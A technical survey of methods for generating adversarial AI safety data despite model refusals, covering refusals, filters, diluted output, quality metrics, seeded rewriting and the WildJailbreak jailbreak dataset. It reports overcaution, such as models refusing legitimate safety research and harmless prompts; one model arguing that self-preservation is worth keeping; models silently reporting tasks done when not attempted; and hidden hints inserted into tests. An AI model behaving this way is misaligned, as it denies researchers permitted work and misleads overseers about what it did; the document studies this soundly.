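# Generating adversarial data with language models that resist producing it: four methods and their tradeoffs

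## Why language models resist writing adversarial examples

In AI safety, an adversarial example is an input or output made to expose a failure in a model or classifier, or to train it against that failure. It might be a request for help with a crime, an abusive comment, or an answer in which an AI system misleads its user. Safety teams need thousands of these examples. Language models could write them much faster than people can, but the companies that develop the most capable models train them to refuse such work.

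The generator is the model that writes the adversarial data, and the target model is the model or classifier that the data will test or train.

The simplest use of the data is testing, in which a team sends harmful requests to a target model and counts how often it complies. The data can also train guard models, the classifiers that companies place around a deployed system to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. A guard model needs both harmless and harmful examples, and while harmless text is plentiful, good harmful examples are scarce. Researchers also want requests that look dangerous but are not, because safety training can lead to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless or legitimate requests, which is found only by testing for it. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) trace that kind of testing from XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts, to OR-Bench,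 which has 80,000.

How much a generator resists depends first on its training. Developers begin by training a network on an enormous body of text, only to predict how the text continues. The result, called a base model, has no habit of following or refusing instructions. Further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind chat products and most paid interfaces. This stage usually includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, meaning that it explicitly decides not to do the task. Some developers also keep an internal helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It would be the obvious generator for adversarial data, but people outside the company can rarely use one.

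Everyone else has to work around the safety training. Some researchers start from real data, some use base models or older models, some split the writing into stages, and some have people write a few examples that a model then expands.

Safety training makes language models resist writing adversarial examples because a harmful request written for a classifier's training set reads just like one written for use. Some of the better evidence on what triggers a refusal comes from cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers share a vocabulary. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests that student teams had put to three models while defending live networks in a sanctioned competition. They tried to predict which requests the models had refused. Predictions based on attack vocabulary and claims of authorization were little better than chance (an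 AUC of 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Predictions based on a numerical representation of each prompt's whole meaning were much better, at 0.827. So the models seem to refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful material, whoever is asking. The students' requests only resembled harmful ones, so someone building an adversarial dataset, who asks for the harmful text itself, is worse off.

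### Refusals, filters and diluted output

A refusal is at least easy to spot. The researcher can count it, try again or switch to another generator.

Refusals can also come from outside the model. Providers often run a separate filter over the requests and answers that pass through their interface, and it can block text that the model would have written or had already written. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish guard model, generated its synthetic prompts with such a filter switched on. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) ran into one in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of how AI models treat one another. In one experiment, they asked coding agents to build a tool that searches for the inputs another model most dislikes. When they passed the finished code to Claude Fable 5.1 for grading, its safety classifier declined about a third of the submissions, and they fell back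 on a different model's verdicts.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a refusal comes from a model or a filter. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each. The prompts came in matched sets of three, which applied the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from the most tightly regulated agents and toxins. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with an interval of roughly 6 to 78 after accounting for the small number of models. *RefusalBench* attributes this difference to the access path, meaning whatever mixture of training and filtering the company ships, and not to the models alone. Strong support comes from a further 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. Anthropic's four models refused them every time,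 and every refusal came back as a block by a content filter.

Their other evidence is weaker. Of Anthropic's refusals in the main test, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which they take as a sign of a few stock templates. But their procedure automatically gave that code to some filter blocks, which may have produced part of the uniformity. They also tried four different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's question) on a smaller set. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. Some of that stability is surely a ceiling effect, since Anthropic's models were already refusing nearly everything at the upper two risk levels. Still, it fits the picture of a filter that responds to content and largely ignores context, in which case explaining a research project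 in the prompt would probably not help.

Models also produce diluted output, which appears to comply but replaces the needed content with placeholders or something milder. A model asked for fifty threatening messages might return fifty that are only irritable, or fifty templates with a bracket where the threat should go. *ToxiGAN* (2026) introduces a system for producing toxic training text and compares it with prompting GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. Even with prompts designed to draw out toxic samples, those models often gave text that was grammatically fluent but "semantically neutral or diluted", which made it less useful for training.

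Dilution can be subtler than a softened insult. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to build a test in which another model works on a coding task rigged to fail. In a sample of 160 of the resulting programs, 56% included wording that hinted to the tested model that the task might be impossible. Claude mentioned the wording to the user in only one case. They investigated whether this was deliberate and concluded that it was much more likely an oversight, but the hints could still mislead someone who runs the test and trusts the result.

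This is the hardest kind of resistance to notice because the model returns no error or apology, software that counts refusals records a success, and nobody reads every example in a run of ten thousand. In *RefusalBench*, 29.1% of all responses were direct refusals and another 15.8% were partial compliance, in which the model addressed the task but left out something substantial. A team that measured only refusals would have counted the partial responses as successes.

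All three kinds of resistance push a dataset towards mild cases, though in different ways. Models refuse more often as requests become more serious, so they produce fewer of the serious examples. Suppose a team asked for equal numbers of examples at three levels of severity, and the generator refused at Grok 4.20's rates for the three risk levels in *RefusalBench* (3.0%, 54.0% and 81.7%). Of the remaining examples, 60% would come from the mildest level and 11% from the most severe. This is only an illustration, because the refusal rates are for protein questions, not requests for training data. Grok 4.20 also had the best score in the study for telling the levels apart, which is desirable in a deployed model but skews the dataset when the model is used as a generator.

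A filter applied to the finished text may also remove the worst examples within a category, even when the model wrote them. Refusal and filtering both leave a visible gap, since the team can see that it asked for a thousand severe examples and received two hundred. Diluted output is harder to notice because all thousand examples arrive labeled "severe" but contain something mild. A guard model trained on them learns the wrong boundary, and a target model tested on them looks safer than it is.

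### Refusals met in legitimate research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, came across the problem while studying whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another model played the user and simulated the results of the assistant's actions.

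They built each scenario from four choices. The first was the motive for the research, which could be safety-relevant (such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or changing its values) or general (such as making it better at math). The second was the activity, such as generating synthetic training data or choosing a monitor for live traffic. The third was whether the model being modified was the assistant itself, and the fourth was whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

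The team found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview frequently refused to help. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed nothing similar. Refusals depended mainly on the motive behind the request. Telling the assistant that it was the model to be changed did not affect the overall refusal rate, and no activity, including data generation, consistently stood out. When the models gave reasons, some objected to the research itself, arguing for example that self-preservation was sometimes valid and worth keeping. Others said that an AI system should have no part in its own training, or that the change was too sweeping to make without human approval.

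These results do not measure how often a typical researcher will meet a refusal. Souly and colleagues chose the safety-relevant motives because earlier conversations suggested that they would provoke unusual behavior, and the simulated user sometimes gave an innocent task a worrying slant. When working alone, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often called the task-completion tool without attempting the task, so in the logs of an unattended run, these refusals look like finished jobs.

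The institute's staff also encountered two refusals during their ordinary work. In one, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format some text that contained the scenario descriptions, and the model declined to help with research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. In the other, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts automatically so that models under evaluation would say they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, and the Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the file. The team calls these cases rare and anecdotal, and two are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the behavior also occurs outside artificial scenarios.

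The cybersecurity data gives a better estimate of the refusal rate in real use. Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI found that the three models refused 12.2% of the students' requests, all of them legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusals were concentrated where defenders most needed help. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system and 34.3% about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs. All three models date from 2024, and the figures are probably too high, because in a check of 200 responses the software that detected refusals counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%.

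Some newer models still refuse many harmless requests. At the harmless level of *RefusalBench*, where the target was an ordinary human protein, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%. Three other Anthropic models refused about a third of the time, and the remaining thirteen models 6% or less. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the same harmless prompts. Both Opus versions refused every prompt at the most dangerous level, so the later one was no more cautious there.

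### Whether stating a purpose helps

The natural response to a refusal is to explain oneself. The evidence on whether this works looks contradictory at first.

*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a small test from 2025, had four models rewrite each of 100 harmful queries from HarmBench, a public benchmark, as a safe paraphrase of the same length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" raised refusals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse, but its output was partial or degraded, so a count of refusals would have missed the effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, completed the task.

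Campbell and colleagues found the same pattern in the competition data, with refusals of 21.8% when students mentioned their authorization and 11.6% when they did not. The students who mentioned it may have been asking for riskier things, so the team had those prompts rewritten to remove the authorization, and refusals fell to 13.7%. That is better evidence, though rewriting can also soften other wording. The study's most dramatic figure, a 50.0% refusal rate when authorization and attack vocabulary appeared together, deserves less weight because the published percentages imply that it rests on about ten prompts. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorization either marks the request as sensitive or resembles the false claims that attackers make. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a separate summary of the work, adds that describing damage already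 under way seemed to reduce refusals slightly, unless the prompt also included attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization.

Cassel and colleagues appear to find the reverse. They asked five models to build rigged, impossible tasks so that the user could collect the most extreme "distress" that another model would express. One version of the request gave no purpose beyond curiosity, one added that the results might inform future research, and one said that this was not for research. Disclaiming research raised the share of requests that Claude Opus 4.8 refused, or carried out only after removing the harmful part, from 15–17% to 51%. The share rose from 13–18% to 55% for Kimi K3, and from 1% or less to between 4% and 10% for the other three models.

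The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. The 2025 test and the competition study add a claim of good purpose to a request that was acceptable without it, and there the claim mostly works as a warning sign. Cassel and colleagues take a request that is dubious without a good purpose and have the user deny having one. Their version with a *positive* hint of research did hardly better than the version with no hint for Opus 4.8 (15% against 17%), and slightly worse for Kimi K3. Opus 4.8 tended to assume that the user was a researcher anyway. A brief mention of research therefore gained little in any of these experiments, and in the most recent one the denial made the result worse. The models are also a year or more apart, and one task was a short paraphrase while the other was a whole program.

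A fuller explanation might work better than a phrase. It worked for the British researcher with Sonnet 4.5 but failed with the Opus 4.5 preview. Cassel and colleagues did not test longer justifications or a conversation with the user. A stated purpose can also change what the model builds without causing any refusal. When they described another experiment as AI welfare research, Opus 4.8 added unrequested protections for the test subject, or declined to build the test as asked, in 98% of cases, compared with 51% when they gave no motive. Some of these protections could alter the measurement.

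Refusal now looks like a small obstacle to designing and coding safety experiments. On the two tasks that Cassel and colleagues consider most valuable for safety, four of the five models never declined and Kimi K3 declined about 1% of the time. Refusal is still a serious obstacle to training a model in ways the generator objects to. Opus 4.8 declined every request to train another model to report contentment or to deny noticing interference with its internal states. Writing harmful text in bulk is a different task, and none of these experiments measures how often current models refuse to do it.

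A team that can choose its generator can easily reduce outright refusals by picking a model that refuses less. Three of the models in *RefusalBench* refused only one in 75 attempts, even on prompts that every model should refuse. Switching models is a less reliable way to avoid dilution. Nine of the 18 frontier models in that study tended to answer the most dangerous prompts with hedges and omissions, and a team can't identify those models from their refusal rates.

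## How the quality of adversarial data is measured

A team needs to check six properties to judge the quality of adversarial data, because a refusal count only shows how much text the generator returned. Each example should be of the intended kind, have the right label, and be coherent. The set should be varied, resemble the inputs the target model will receive in use, and include cases that the target gets wrong.

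A team can measure most of these properties on the data itself. It can also train a classifier on the data and test it on real, held-out cases. The classifier's performance is the data's downstream utility, which is what ultimately matters for training data. But each measurement requires a training run and real examples, which the team may not have. Checks on the data itself require much less, though the evidence so far suggests that they predict downstream utility poorly.

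### Checking individual examples

An adversarial example has to do what the team asked for. A toxic comment has to be toxic and a deceptive answer has to deceive, so diluted output fails. With thousands of examples to check, teams often have another model score them. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and UMass Lowell produced harmful text by steering, which shifts a model's internal state towards a concept while it writes. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each text showed the concept. In a small trial, its ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of the larger Opus. That supports using the cheaper model, but both models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

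The label of a generated example normally comes from the instruction, so every diluted example is also mislabeled. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) recommends treating these first labels as weak and cleaning them before training. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* for a set of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, where high stakes means that an AI system's answer could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote the examples, then rated the stakes of each one and its confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 10. The team dropped every example with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. The remaining labels are probably cleaner, but a filter like this also makes errors, and it removes the borderline cases that a classifier is most likely to get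 wrong.

Coherence is hard to score automatically because reward models, which developers train to rate answers, tend to penalize harmful text. A fluent insult can therefore score as low as gibberish. Deshpande and colleagues avoided this problem by using a reward model that scores coherence separately.

An example's difficulty can be measured by how often the target fails on it, but mislabeled examples also look difficult because the target is marked wrong when it answers correctly. Difficult examples are also not always the best ones for training. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. In one experiment, models spent ten rounds writing examples to attack the current probe. This raised the AUC over the starting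 probes by 0.12 for one concept, 0.05 for another and less than 0.01 for a third. The attacks never produced a better training set than the best ordinary prompt did.

Resemblance to real use is the hardest property to check without real data, and even simple features such as length can shift. In the steering study, stronger steering mostly shortened the smaller generator's answers and lengthened the larger one's. A classifier trained on either set could learn to rely on length. Similarly, a classifier trained on off-policy data, which comes from a different model than the one being monitored, could learn to rely on the generating model's style or content.

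### Measuring variety

A set of examples can be repetitive even when each text in it has a varied vocabulary, so variety needs to be measured both within single texts and across the set. For single texts, Deshpande and colleagues used MTLD, the average length of the runs of words over which the share of distinct words stays above a threshold. For whole sets, they used file compression. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a high compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) means low variety. They also divided the number of distinct four-word sequences in the set by the total number. Fifty copies of one threat with a varied vocabulary would get a good MTLD score, but if no sequence recurs within the threat, the four-word measure would be only 1/50, or 0.02.

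Both measures for whole sets depend on text length. Cutting the texts to a common length before measuring, as Deshpande and colleagues did for compression, reduces this bias but does not remove it.

Steering mainly reduced variety across the set. Variety on the compression measure fell as steering grew stronger in seven of eight combinations of generator and concept, with correlations as low as −0.93. Variety within single texts fell less, so someone reading the examples one by one could easily miss the problem. Ordinary instruction and safety training seems to narrow a model's output in a similar way, which is one reason to consider base models as generators.

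Requests can also be near-duplicates when their wording differs slightly. To find these in two widely used safety datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) converted each request into a numerical representation of its meaning and compared every pair. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate at a similarity of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99, which is almost an exact copy. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench had less duplication than AdvBench, with 16% of its requests duplicated, compared with 3.5% of its own math sample.

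The AdvBench figures are high by any standard, though math problems are an unusual comparison for harmful requests. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates, using a threshold of 0.9, 207 of the 520 requests remained. If the other 313 add no information, the margin of error on an AdvBench result is about 1.6 times as wide as one calculated from all 520.

None of these measures shows whether a set covers the right kinds of examples. Checkervarty studied this for three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each concept had four to six kinds of conversation, and for any single kind, a probe typically made half of its possible improvement within 7 to 17 examples. Training on one kind of high-stakes conversation transferred almost fully to the other kinds, but transfer was much weaker for instruction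 following. As a result, half the improvement on mixed data typically took 22 examples for high-stakes situations and 164 for instruction following. A team can measure this transfer on its own generated data before deciding how much more to produce. It is unknown whether the pattern holds beyond these three concepts.

### Unnatural cue words

Golchin and Wetter also counted the most frequent words and short phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Many were what they call triggering cues, expressions that make bad intent obvious. Some are single loaded words, such as "steal", and others are phrases whose words are harmless separately but suggest wrongdoing together, such as "without getting caught".

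They argue that people with bad intentions rarely talk like this, because it would give them away. That is plausible, but the count covers only the two datasets, with no real harmful requests for comparison. It shows that the cues are very common, but only the argument supports the claim that they are unrealistic.

Cue words matter for training because a classifier can learn them in place of harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and got over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But a simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually scored above 95% too. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. The probes recognized only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless, compared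 with 83% to 100% after GPT-4o paraphrased the same innocent content. Vocabulary also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarmingly worded prompts.

Generated data has the same weakness. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes conversations, it relied too heavily on particular words to convey the stakes. They had it invent varied situations first, then used a classifier that ignores word order to remove examples dominated by such words. A similar classifier can check any adversarial dataset with little compute. If it separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones almost perfectly, a more powerful classifier trained on the dataset may learn little beyond the vocabulary.

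### Testing steered text as training data

Deshpande and colleagues then measured downstream utility for four concepts: hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), toxicity, and unfaithfulness (giving answers that a supplied document does not support). For each concept, they took an existing dataset and replaced its positive examples, which show the bad behavior, with steered text. They trained a detector on the steered text and the original negative examples, then tested it on the dataset's own test examples.

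They also trained detectors on the original data and on positives obtained by prompting alone. Prompting was a strong baseline because the team had improved the prompts over four to six rounds. The table gives the detectors' AUC on the test data.

| Concept | Original positives | Prompted positives | Best steered positives | Steered configurations that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
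| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 31 of 52 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered configuration beat prompting on three of the four concepts, but only 41 of the 136 configurations did so, and a team that picked one at random would usually have done better with a carefully written prompt. Comparing the best configurations also favors steering, because it sets the best of at least 28 attempts against a single prompted dataset. On hallucination, steering won by only about 0.002, and both detectors were nearly perfect. The gains on sycophancy and unfaithfulness are more convincing.

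Detectors trained on the original positives scored higher on every concept than those trained on generated replacements, and on sycophancy the gap was 0.16. Part of that lead probably arises because the original training examples come from the same dataset as the test examples. Replacing all the positives is also a harsher test than most teams would face in practice. When generated examples were added to the original ones instead, even poor steered text produced detectors about as good as those trained on the original data alone. Deshpande and colleagues chose replacement because it makes the differences between configurations visible.

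Surprisingly, raw success, meaning how strongly the text showed the intended concept, correlated negatively with the detector's performance. The correlations were −0.41 for sycophancy, −0.57 for unfaithfulness, −0.77 for hallucination and −0.79 for toxicity. The likely reason is that stronger steering raises success but damages coherence and variety. Given these correlations, a team choosing its settings by success alone would often choose badly. Because all three properties changed together, the correlations do not show that weaker examples are better in themselves.

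### Combining the measures

To balance the three properties, Deshpande and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean of success (S), coherence (C) and diversity (D), after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1:

H = 3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

Suppose one dataset scores 0.9 for success, 0.8 for coherence and 0.2 for diversity. Its harmonic mean is H = 3 / (1.11 + 1.25 + 5.00), or about 0.41. A second dataset that scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 has H = 3 / (1.67 + 1.43 + 1.67), or about 0.63. The ordinary average is 0.63 for both. A single low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, so even with perfect success and coherence, the first dataset would reach only 0.43.

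The formula is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Across the 28 main configurations for each concept, the correlation between H and detector performance ranged from 0.10 to 0.49, depending on the concept and the measure of diversity. H therefore accounts for between 1% and about a quarter of the variation in performance. Only four of the twelve correlations were statistically significant. Coherence alone correlated more strongly with performance on three concepts, at 0.60 to 0.88, but its correlation on sycophancy was strongly negative, at −0.69. The main advantage of H is that all twelve of its correlations were positive.

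In a follow-up on unfaithfulness with 24 other configurations, the correlations were much stronger, at 0.62 to 0.65. This is encouraging, but the follow-up covered only one concept and one steering method. H is also rescaled so that the worst configuration in each batch scores 0 and the best scores 1, which means it can rank the configurations within a batch but can't show whether any of them is good enough to use. It also doesn't measure resemblance to real cases.

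### Why the test set needs a different source

Developers usually test a classifier on data they set aside before training. With generated data, this overstates performance because the same generator wrote both the training and test data. The phrases and sentence structures it uses most often appear in both, so a classifier that has learned them scores well without having learned much about harm. If the generator diluted its "severe" examples, a classifier that learned the wrong boundary from them will score well on test examples with the same flaw. If the generator never produced some kind of attack, the test will not include it either.

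*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained classifiers on pictures from 13 image generators and tested each one on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs. The classifier trained on Flux-dev pictures was 95.5% accurate on new Flux-dev pictures and 19.3% accurate on real photographs. A classifier trained on real photographs was 73.0% accurate on the real test photographs.

The generated tests also ranked the generators wrongly. SDXL turbo had the highest score on its own images, 99.2%, but its classifier reached only 10.3% on real photographs, one of the worst results. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 79.6% on its own images and had the best result on real photographs, 45.5%.

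*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) compared classifiers trained on generated images and found that those with higher error on synthetic tests also tended to have higher error on real ones. A synthetic test may therefore help a team choose between classifiers trained on the same data, but it gives little indication of how well the chosen one will work in use.

For text, the closest evidence concerns shared datasets rather than a shared generator. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts on 18 public datasets. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the overall AUC was 0.912. Across four models, the drop from ordinary cross-validation ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The drop varied even more between datasets,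 with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

One reason is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier identified the source of a prompt with 96.6% accuracy, and since many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, the source often reveals the label. A team that generates its harmful examples and collects its harmless ones elsewhere creates the same shortcut. But the gap remained on datasets that mix both classes. Fomin also warns that leaving out one dataset will understate the problem when the others were built in a similar way, as they would be if one generator had written them all.

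Checkervarty's results suggest that generated tests also exaggerate how well a classifier handles kinds of example it wasn't trained on. Probes trained on one kind of generated conversation and tested on other generated kinds had a typical AUC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following. With examples from existing datasets, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. As more data was generated, probes trained on it leveled off at an AUC between 0.84 and 0.96 on a given kind of conversation, while probes trained on examples from the existing datasets reached 0.99 to 1.00.

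Generated training data can still work well. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes only on text from GPT-4o, and the best had an average AUC above 0.95 on outside datasets, most of them written by people. In the same tests, however, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when set to raise false alarms on 1% of low-stakes ones, a weakness that matters in deployment. Adding as few as 32 examples from the intended deployment to the training data improved performance noticeably.

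A test set of real examples can be small and still useful. If a guard model catches 90 of 100 real harmful examples, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which is small enough to reveal many of the gaps that Fomin found. The test labels also need some independence from the model that wrote the training data. GPT-4o wrote McKenzie and colleagues' training data and also labeled their outside test data, so its mistakes could have appeared in both. They labeled a sample by hand, and their labels largely agreed with GPT-4o's.

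## Starting from real data

People already write the harmful requests, abusive posts and manipulative conversations that safety teams need. A team can collect this material from chat logs, public forums or incident records, select the relevant cases and remove personal details. The cases then serve as seeds, which are examples that a model varies or rewrites to make new ones.

A seed supplies much of what the generator would otherwise have to invent. Its topic and wording come from a real person, including the slang, typing errors and half-explained background. It also conveys that person's intent, often without the obvious cue words that Golchin and Wetter found throughout AdvBench. Suppose a man asks how to follow his former partner's movements, claiming to be worried about her. A generator that varies his message only needs to change the people, the place and the phrasing. Without the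 message, it would have to invent the man, his excuse and his way of writing, and over thousands of examples it would probably repeat the same few of each.

Selecting seeds is hard because a message can lose its meaning outside its conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) kept users' last messages fixed and removed the earlier turns, which materially changed 44.7% of the AI answers. A harmful request may therefore look innocent without the turns that explain it. Using only one-message conversations avoids this problem but misses harm that builds up over several turns.

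### What models do with harmful text they are given

Rewriting a seed still requires a model to handle harmful text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine harmless tasks, such as translating, summarizing or polishing user-supplied text. The study paired each task with 1,357 harmful texts and used OpenAI's moderation classifier to count the harmful responses.

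On average, 51.2% of translations, 40.0% of summaries and 31.9% of polished texts were harmful. Polishing is the closest of these tasks to rewriting a seed. When the models had to write new posts on the same topic, mostly from their own knowledge, only 7.1% of responses were harmful. In a more controlled comparison, Chu and colleagues asked six models for the same kind of post, based either on the supplied text alone or on the text plus the model's own knowledge. For four of the models, the share of harmful posts was 9 to 32 percentage points higher with the supplied text alone. The two Llama models wrote nothing harmful in either case. Models therefore seem more likely to reproduce harmful material than to invent it, which is the main practical argument for starting from seeds.

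The remaining responses could be refusals, softened versions or answers that missed the task. Chu and colleagues do not report how many were refusals, so these figures are not refusal rates. The classifier also agreed with human readers on only about 81% of a sample of 600 responses. Still, if two thirds of polished texts come back harmless, a team that rewrites seeds this way will have a low yield (the share of generated examples that survive filtering and checking).

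The yield would also depend on the kind of harm. Across the nine tasks, the models gave a harmful response about 53% of the time for graphic violence and 10% for hate speech. A team that started with equal numbers of seeds for each could end up with five times as many violent examples as hateful ones. The choice of model matters too. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses 35.5% of the time, the older GPT-4 Turbo 21.7% and Llama 3 4.3%.

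Chu and colleagues regard this willingness as a safety flaw, because the ethics of human translation require translators to turn down some texts. When they told the models to check the supplied text for safety first, harmful responses fell sharply. If developers train future models to make this check by default, rewriting will become harder for researchers too.

In the same study, Chu and colleagues ran a small check on whether rewriting a seed changes how it works as a test. They had models without safety training rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum. The moderation classifier still flagged 184 of the rewrites, and the researchers ran the nine tasks on these and on the original posts. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses on an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks for the real posts and 3.20 for the rewritten ones, and no model's two averages differed by more than 3%. The researchers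 report no significant differences, but they name no statistical test and give no margins of error.

Nine close matches are encouraging, but 184 pairs are only enough to rule out fairly large differences. If the difference within a pair typically varied by two tasks, the margin of error on a model's average would be about 0.3 tasks, which is more than Llama 3's average of 0.2. A problem affecting 1% of rewrites would have about a one in six chance of not appearing in the sample. The team also dropped the 16 rewrites that no longer counted as harmful, so the comparison leaves out the cases where rewriting clearly failed.

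Chu and colleagues use the check to justify their main dataset, in which a model invented both the harmful questions and the answers. The check gives little support for that dataset, because the rewritten posts kept the meaning of real ones. It is better evidence for rewriting, at least for short forum posts used as test inputs. The check did not test whether a guard model learns as much from rewritten posts as from real ones.

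### WildTeaming and WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak, the best-known training dataset of this kind, borrows something more abstract than topics or wording. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, studied jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safety training. It introduced the WildTeaming method and used it to build the dataset.

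The team started with two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They took the one-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, sent the prompts to a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics for framing or disguising a request. GPT-4 then searched the full set for these tactics and for new ones. It found about 105,000 instances, which the team grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters.

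WildJailbreak combines these tactics with requests in four types of data, for a total of about 262,000 prompts with responses.

| Type | Examples | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4, across 13 categories of risk |
| Direct, harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4, asked for prompts that only look unsafe |
| Adversarial, harmful | 82,728 | Direct harmful prompts, rewritten by Mixtral or GPT-4 with two to seven mined tactics |
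| Adversarial, harmless | 78,706 | Direct harmless prompts, rewritten in a similar way |

GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, which refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones. Two classifiers filtered the adversarial harmful prompts, removing rewrites that had drifted off topic or become too mild. This filtering directly checks for diluted output.

So only the tactics come from real users. GPT-4 invented WildJailbreak's harmful requests, and their topics and intentions may have the usual weaknesses of generated data. One of the direct harmful prompts the paper prints as representative only asks for a psychiatric diagnosis. A single example doesn't show how common such mild prompts are, but the paper's two filters, for mildness and drift, were applied to the rewrites and not to the direct prompts.

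The paper's main claim about diversity is that WildTeaming finds up to 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier methods, but that multiple depends heavily on which method it is compared with. The team gave each method 30 attempts per request and averaged its success at finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks. A method that always found exactly one attack would score 20%. AutoDAN, one of the earlier methods, scored 19% to 20%, and WildTeaming scored about 4.5 times as high on the same models. WildTeaming scored only 1.1 to 1.5 times as high as PAIR, the strongest alternative, but also needed fewer attempts on most models.

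Real users' prompts also contained more distinct tactics than any other source, but the team examined 16,854 of them and only 400 from PAIR. A fairer comparison is the average number of tactics per prompt, which was 6.3 for real prompts, 3.9 to 4.7 for three automated attack methods, and about 2 for earlier safety training data.

To test the dataset, the team trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with and without 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Adding WildJailbreak reduced the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench from 59.1% to 3.1%. It raised the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts only from 8.4% to 8.8%, and scores on general tasks barely changed. The harmless examples were needed to prevent excessive refusals. A model trained only on the harmful half refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on all four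 types.

The results also show that test data from the same source as the training data can understate a model's remaining weakness. The attack success rate fell from 71.0% to 1.7% on WildJailbreak's own held-out attacks, but only from 66.0% to 14.0% on a separate set of jailbreaks written by people. The final rate was about eight times higher on the second set.

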